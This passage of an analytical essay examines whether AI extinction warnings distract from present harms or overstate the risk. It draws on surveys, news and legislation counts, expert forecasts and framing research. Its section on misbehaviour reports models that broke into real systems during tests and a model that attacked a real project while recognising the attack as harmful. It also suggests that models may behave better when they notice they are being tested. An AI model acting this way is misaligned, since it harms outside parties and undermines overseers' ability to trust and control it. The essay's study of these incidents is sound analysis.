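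Some of their evidence is weak. They argue that companies do not steer discussion towards the future, citing the head of Google, who called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. But a company that apologizes for an embarrassing product may still prefer legislators to talk about something else. Newsom's veto is also weak evidence, because the legislature had already spent time on the bill, and critics say the warnings take up legislative time, among other things. One author, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

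Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures compete. Removing biased and toxic material from training data makes sense for someone worried about discrimination, but it might do nothing about a system that resists human control. They conclude that the hypothesis is largely unsupported, which is a weaker claim than saying it is false.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, once argued that the warnings distract from present harms, but now says he was wrong. He thinks the argument has not held up as a claim about either individual opinions or the coalitions that influence policy. News coverage and funding need to be considered separately, because editors and foundations have fixed amounts of space and money to divide among topics.

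### Three experiments on individual concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether the warnings distract individuals from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

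Three groups each read five headlines with a few introductory lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate dangers and the third about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened, though only the third experiment asked all three questions.

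The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The intervals are approximations calculated from the published P values. Where P rounds to zero, the table gives the widest interval consistent with that rounding.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
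| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
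| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of how capable it is of causing immediate harm, and may have raised them. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

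Only one result favours the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few results should look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, so a small effect remains possible. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which fits the evidence better than the paper's unqualified title.

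The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants in the third experiment rated existential and immediate harms as roughly equal in impact if they occurred, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity. They may have given both a high score because the scale didn't let them indicate that one was thousands of times worse.

Seeing five headlines once is not much like following the news for years. Repeated warnings might gradually set the agenda, or people might tire of them, but a survey that lasts a few minutes wouldn't detect either effect. Many people in the control group had probably already heard the warnings by 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure.

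The questionnaire also asked everyone directly about AI's effects. Outside a survey, people distracted from a harm such as wage theft by software would never think about it, but asking them to rate it reminds them of it. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were also not editors or legislators, who have to choose which subjects to drop. Other experiments test which messages lead people to act.

### News coverage and funding

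Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find and sort the negative effects of AI mentioned in 16,312 articles. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks.

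Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about present harms, the loss would have been about one article in 14. Environmental harms, at 1.9%, look much more neglected than bias or job losses, but the count gives no evidence that talk of extinction is the reason. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly finds that journalists emphasize tangible harms to society more than researchers do.

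The model's sorting was fairly rough, and one total for almost three years can't be used to tell whether coverage of present harms fell after the warnings of spring 2023. A front-page article also counts the same as one that hardly anybody read.

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from late 2023 for evidence of changes over time. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk. The analysis covered new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of prominent critics, grants to the critics' organizations and a comparison with environmentalism. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, and the critics gained followers faster than before.

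The analysis also included a statistical model of searches since January 2022 that controlled for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.49). Searches for "copyright" fell by about 0.3 (0.10 to 0.44), but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing besides interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so the results are weak evidence against displacement.

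Grants for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

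The campaign against extinction has still attracted very large gifts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical paper, points out that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million. This sum is hundreds of times the Algorithmic Justice League's grant, which may explain some of the resentment. But it took money from work on bias or surveillance only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. There seems to be no count of grants to the two camps more recent than the one covering a few months in 2023. This is a serious gap, because foundations plan years ahead and those months were too short a period for much displacement to appear.

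### Lawmakers' time

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the best case for the distraction hypothesis. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting should concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits concentrate on warming and not on the loss of habitats. That may justify the agenda, but the summit had a fixed number of hours, so the discussion of existential risk still left less time for present harms.

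Recent counts from American states suggest that legislatures spend little time on superintelligence. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. Of these, 61% covered discrimination or toxic content, 44% covered privacy, and none covered the risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human ones. That risk appeared in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. If the committees neglected other harms, worry about this risk was not the reason.

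State bills follow a similar pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) classifies 2.9% of state AI bills under frontier or foundation models and 5.4% under AI safety. Employment accounts for 9.6%, health for 8.8%, and automated decisions and other high-risk uses for 11.7%. States passed 144 AI laws that year, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the two that made headlines were the frontier safety laws of California and New York. The warnings may therefore take up a larger share of press coverage than of state law.

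The share looks somewhat larger among laws that put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Only 28 of the 144 do so, and the two safety laws make up about 7% of those. Counting laws is also a poor way to measure legislative time, since one contested bill can occupy a legislature for longer than 20 minor ones.

Laws on both kinds of harm kept increasing in 2026. States had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 laws on data centres by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press's *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Illinois became the third state with a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, lists chatbots, children and high-risk uses as the year's main concerns. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* adds that Massachusetts, Michigan,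 Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah were considering bills on catastrophic risk. There is no sign so far that legislation on other subjects has shrunk as these bills have spread, as it should have if they were crowding it out.

Some measures address both present harms and possible future ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required reports on the largest models, also dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". However, the order did not show how agencies would choose between the two concerns when staff or money ran short.

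Present harms may be getting too little attention because of other claims about AI, rather than the warnings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three recurring claims, which industry witnesses made and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must stay ahead. Sam Altman told the senators that future systems might help to cure cancer, though current ones could not. In a later hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

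According to Leach, promises about AI drew attention away from the people it was already hurting. Senators also heard the warnings. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he dismissed the idea of a pause, which he thought would not happen. The same optimism about AI seems to have set the state committees' priorities. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees' reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks in every sector and mentioned no risks for agriculture.

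Leach selected quotations to illustrate themes and did not measure how much time each theme took, so she can't say whether promises displaced more discussion than warnings did. Two of the six hearings were about present harms to journalism and from election deepfakes. But her explanation fits the state reports better than the distraction hypothesis does, since promises of economic growth appear throughout the reports and they never mention rogue AI.

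### The march of February 2026

People who campaign about superintelligence and people who campaign about present harms have worked together, which suggests that the two concerns don't always compete. On 28 February 2026, two British groups marched together through London's King's Cross, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI wants to halt the development of frontier models because they might end humanity. Pull the Plug concentrates on existing harms and wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

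Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that about 300 people joined a protest march, and that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Some marchers feared extinction, others talked about the water that data centres use, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI companies copied their work. One speaker, who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Pull the Plug's co-founder Frieda Lurken said of present harms and future catastrophes that "the two things don't have to be played out against each other".

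Such cooperation is easiest when both sides want the same thing. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers demanded that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI. A pause would suit both an illustrator worried about her income and someone worried about human extinction. The partners would find it harder to agree on whether a new regulator should spend its first year on biased hiring software or on models that might escape control. Some partners might also object that PauseAI's British branch regards worries about jobs partly as a way to get people worried about extinction.

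At least one marcher feared the reverse, that complaints about tech billionaires would distract from the warnings. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, the marcher liked the chant "'Cause we don't wanna die" but thought the event had mostly been about "Billionaire Tech CEOs Bad", and expected to regret having gone if journalists reported it that way.

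## Whether the warnings are overstated

How much attention the warnings deserve depends partly on whether they exaggerate. A warning is overstated if it claims more than the evidence supports, which is different from being false. Someone who announces without evidence that a bridge will fall tomorrow has overstated the danger, even if the bridge does fall. Critics of superintelligence warnings allege four kinds of overstatement:

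- The probability is too high. A speaker says 50% when the evidence supports 1%.
- The date is too early. A speaker expects superintelligence in five years when fifty is more likely.
- The speaker is too confident. The evidence supports "could kill everyone", and the speaker says "will".
- The policy conclusion is too strong. A speaker demands a ban when the danger justifies only testing.

A warning can have one of these faults without the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title gives no date, so nobody can call it premature, but it presents the outcome as certain. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes Jacob Coxon's statement that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a much bolder claim about timing, though it presents the outcome only as a possibility.

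### Doubts about the technology

If nobody will build superintelligence soon, the warnings give too high a probability or too early a date. O'Shaughnessy made this argument in September 2023 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He thought most of the urgency came from extrapolating a single trend, in which more data and computing power had produced better models. That trend might end if developers ran out of good text to train on or investors tired of paying. Models also invented facts and performed badly on anything unfamiliar, and many computer scientists thought reliable systems would need breakthroughs that might never come.

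These were reasonable doubts in 2023, but the essay is now mainly of historical interest. Investors have since paid far more, and models have improved faster than most forecasters expected. O'Shaughnessy was right that nothing guaranteed the trend would continue, but it wasn't certain to stop either, so his argument was a reason to prepare for both possibilities.

In November 2025, El Louadi tried to show that AI progress was already slowing. Annual spending on AI research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6 over roughly the same period. The comparison proves little because MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 90% can't gain another 16 points, however much it improves.

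El Louadi also argues that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one is near. But those years are weak evidence, because I. J. Good's reasoning applies only to machines that can design better machines, and for most of that period no machine could do any AI research. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites one that can do a little, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. The same paper notes that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, so El Louadi's claim that no explosion has occurred still stands.

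Researchers disagree about how capable AI systems will become. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may know more about the latest models, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism, and interviews cannot show which.

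### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could become as important as electricity or the internet. But they expect it to take decades to transform the economy, as those technologies did, because firms and governments will have to reorganize around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, such as in hospitals, because regulators and the fear of lawsuits hold it back.

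Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A system's power depends on the money, machines and permissions that people give it, so they argue that its owners can control it with familiar security methods, such as restricting what it can access and monitoring it with other programs. They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, or strengthening society's defences so that accidents and attacks do less damage. They oppose restricting who may build powerful models because that would concentrate power in a few companies.

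If critics who expect slow adoption are right, many warnings give too early a date and draw too strong a policy conclusion. The best reply is that slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection if the danger starts inside an AI company. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new model, but the company that built it can use it for AI research immediately, and Good's intelligence explosion would require only one such company.

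The premise about control is harder to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that engineers already run dangerous machinery safely by limiting what it can do. Their opponents answer that a system much more capable than its overseers would find ways around the limits, or persuade someone to lift them. Experience with present systems cannot settle the dispute, which is about whether methods that work on those systems would work on superintelligence.

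Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, objects mainly to the policy conclusion. He argues that there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, so existing laws, with some changes, should be enough to deal with any threats. He says Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, both take this view. The Khan post he quotes only partly supports him, since she also wrote that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

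Regulating AI field by field makes sense for a diagnostic tool that misreads scans, because health regulators understand hospitals. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because the same model may be used in every field and the warnings concern what it might do outside all of them. Much existing law also punishes companies only after they have done harm, which would be useless after human extinction. Lind's argument therefore holds only if the risk of extinction is negligible.

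### Panic and framing

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, object to the tone of the warnings and its effect on policy. They define a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. They say news outlets competed in 2023 to print the most outlandish claims about AI, which peaked in June with a *Time* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". They argue that frightened policymakers may then adopt rules that prevent useful innovation.

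They list four signs of technopanic in a piece of writing:

- It describes technology as godlike or the end times as near.
- It keeps alluding to films such as *The Terminator*, and goes on to sympathize with violence or uprisings against technology.
- It calls for sweeping controls, perhaps including surveillance or military action.
- It ignores the costs of what it recommends.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that a technology can cause panic and still be dangerous. This weakens their concept of panic, because their definition would also cover an intense response to a real threat. Anyone who had good evidence that machines were about to kill everyone would sound apocalyptic and ask for sweeping controls. A better test is whether people ignore the downsides of the controls they propose, since that is a fault whether or not the danger is real. Yudkowsky, their first example of extreme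 rhetoric, does not entirely fail this test, because he acknowledged a serious downside of his proposal. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international agreement, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Many readers found this appalling.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also write that existential risk gets most of the attention while the press plays down other risks. The count by Allaham and colleagues shows that this was not true of English-language news as a whole, though it may have been true of some front pages in the spring of 2023.

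Ball, a science writer, thinks the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities. He complains that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best, and rarely ask where their claims come from. That is a fair criticism of many interviews, but it cannot replace an argument about probabilities, because a 10% risk of extinction would warrant a response however badly the industry had described it.

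Ball's headline summary calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". His own mention of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* counts against this, because the book was published before OpenAI and Anthropic were founded.

### What AI researchers say

Surveys can show whether the warnings go beyond what researchers in general believe. The longest-running one comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts released in 2026, presents the 2024 results, and its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time. It has explained its methods in most detail for the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

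In that survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

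A speaker who puts the risk at 5% or 10% is close to the typical researcher in these results, and one who says 50% is well above. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites more extreme estimates in both directions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that is normal for a survey with around 20,000 invitations, but it could skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

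AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the result was not due to an excess of committed worriers. But if people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, that answer may not reflect much thought. Some respondents may have used 5% just to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

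The answers also depend on the question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked another random group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined, yet the median estimate rose to 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaints that the survey's framing inflates the danger.

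Answers about dates vary even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the journal version of the 2023 survey, reports a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116, although a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job.

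Grace concludes that the figures are rough estimates. They still refute the old assurance that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and they justify a serious investigation of the danger.

Less careful surveys can be badly misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a similar question beforehand, gave an average answer of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. People who choose to attend such an event are not representative of other groups.

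### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he invited. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
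|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

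The first two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, since someone who believes the risk is 2% but keeps hearing that it is 50% should agree with both.

Field found that the answers tended to form two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off. Others expected it to become an agent that resists control. He thinks many sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is Bostrom's thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist being switched off. Respondents were also asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those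 familiar with the term, 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The influence could also run the other way, since people who think the risks are overstated may have less reason to learn about them. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported Field's work, and they would naturally know the terms and take the danger seriously. When Field gave respondents a short passage on the subject to read, their opinions hardly moved, though one would expect a larger change if they had lacked only information.

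### Why the probabilities are hard to check

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. But nobody has a record of past superintelligences or an accepted theory of how they would behave, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

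Forecasters usually earn trust by being right about many similar events. A meteorologist's forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Human extinction can happen only once, and survival provides little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one expert puts the risk over the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first expert is then giving survival a 90% chance, and the second is giving it 99.9%. If humanity survives, someone who began by trusting them equally should still put about 47% of their trust in the first.

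The published figures are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects three given by people who work or have worked at the leading companies:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within a decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, on the assumption that there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

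Williams sounds far more pessimistic than Hubinger, but the two might agree about the overall risk if Williams thought regulation very likely. Estimates given in words are even harder to compare than numerical ones. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which one reader could take to mean 1% and another 30%.

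"Catastrophe" is another ambiguous word. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. For 18 of them, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nobody did anything new to prevent it. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses an even lower threshold. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave 70%. A campaigner who cited either study as evidence that extinction is likely would be overstating its findings.

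In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. The superforecasters are better at forecasting in general and the experts know more about AI, so it isn't obvious whom to believe.

### The record on pace

Forecasts about the speed of progress are much easier to check. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.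 They reached 94% by September.

Mathematics provides another example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem").

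Over this period, the people who expected the least progress were the most wrong, so critics can no longer dismiss the warnings by saying that people who work in AI always expect too much too soon. An early date for superintelligence can still be an overstatement, because company leaders did predict slightly too much and none of these forecasts was about superintelligence. A system that proves theorems better than anyone may be much worse at running a business or deceiving a government.

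Fast progress is also weak evidence of whether superintelligence would kill anyone. It matters mainly because it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. If the superforecasters of 2022 gave a low estimate of extinction risk because they expected AI to advance slowly, they should probably raise it. They have less reason to do so if they thought people would keep control however fast AI advanced.

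### The record on misbehaviour

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about the control of AI systems. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

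In a similar case, a model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, though the institute says no harm resulted. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" reports that when the institute's researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

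These incidents weaken two of the critics' arguments. El Louadi wrote in 2025 that alignment problems were ordinary engineering difficulties and that standard techniques were steadily reducing failures. That confidence is harder to justify when a model can recognize an action as harmful and take it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on owners to restrict what their systems can reach, but in Anthropic's four cases the restrictions failed because of human error. The two could fairly answer that better security practice would have prevented those failures.

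The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, without enough regard for the effects on other people, and there is no sign that they had plans of their own or tried to avoid being shut down. People discovered what had happened and dealt with it. The UK institute also found that newer models attacked less, although they more often said that they were being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Predicting extinction from these cases requires assuming that misbehaviour will persist as systems become more capable and that people will at some point be unable to stop it. These assumptions are plausible, but the incidents do not establish either of them.

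### Whether extreme warnings backfire

Some critics think that extreme warnings are a mistake in practice, whatever the true risk. They predict that the people giving the warnings will lose credibility, especially if the disasters don't happen, and that frightened legislators will pass bad laws. O'Shaughnessy gave the example of requiring companies to get a licence before training an advanced model, which he thought would hurt small firms and open-source developers and slow scientific progress. He argued that measures aimed only at superintelligence are especially likely to cost a lot and achieve little, because they do nothing about the problems AI already causes.

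The two predictions conflict, since a warning that nobody believes will not frighten a legislature. But both could come true in turn if legislators passed a harsh law in alarm, regretted it when nothing happened, and then ignored a better-founded warning ten years later.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that softening the message has already failed. Yudkowsky refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In a 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", Soares urged people who work on AI policy to say what they believe. In his experience, a speaker who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches listeners that the belief is embarrassing. They are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats it as a serious and widely shared concern.

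Whether softer warnings have failed depends on what they were for. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 helped bring about summits and testing institutes, a good result for anyone who wanted governments to study the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, which neither the statement nor their own blunter approach has produced. Soares's observations about listeners are weaker evidence than an experiment, because he chose his audiences and already believed in the approach.

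Their case for honesty is stronger than their case about tactics. If an adviser privately fears extinction but talks to a senator only about deepfakes, the senator may write a law that does nothing about the risk of extinction. She may also stop trusting him when she learns what he really thinks. Both risks exist whether or not frank warnings persuade more people.

The same principle should restrain most speakers, though. A researcher who thinks the risk is 5% would have to say so and admit how rough the figure is, which would sound much milder than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Huw Price is right that even a small chance of so great a loss deserves attention, the researcher has little need to exaggerate.

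## How framing affects the public

Nate Soares thinks that speaking frankly about extinction makes listeners take the danger seriously, while his critics think it makes the speaker less credible. Researchers have begun to test both predictions. People who read or hear warnings about AI usually become somewhat more worried. But when researchers compare how well different warnings would motivate people to act, warnings about extinction tend to rank last.

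### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, give each group a different message and ask everyone the same questions. One group, the control, usually gets no message or a neutral one. Random assignment makes large groups similar in age, politics and previous opinions, so a difference in their answers that is too big to be luck comes from the message. Suppose 40% of a control group and 46% of people who have just read a warning favour an AI treaty. The best estimate is that the warning raised support by six percentage points, though with 500 people in each group the true effect could be anything from roughly zero to 12.

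The result also depends on whether researchers measure a warning's effect on people's belief in a risk, their support for a policy, or their behavior. Someone who believes in the danger may still oppose a ban, and someone who wants a ban may never write to a legislator.

Action is the hardest of these to measure, so many researchers ask people what they would be willing to do, although answering doesn't commit them to doing it. Attitudes are not a reliable substitute for action either. When researchers had AI chatbots try to persuade people, the conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by almost 20 percentage points, but how much a conversation changed attitudes did not predict how much it changed behaviour.

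### When fear works

Superintelligence warnings are fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to change what people think or do. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential theory of when fear appeals succeed, the extended parallel process model. According to Witte, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore it if it seems slight, but if it seems large, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine. Otherwise they try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

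The 2015 meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear*, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put the typical person who received one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people about something effective they could do, and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit. Messages without such advice still had a small effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Witte seems to have been right that offering a remedy helps, but too pessimistic about messages that don't offer one.

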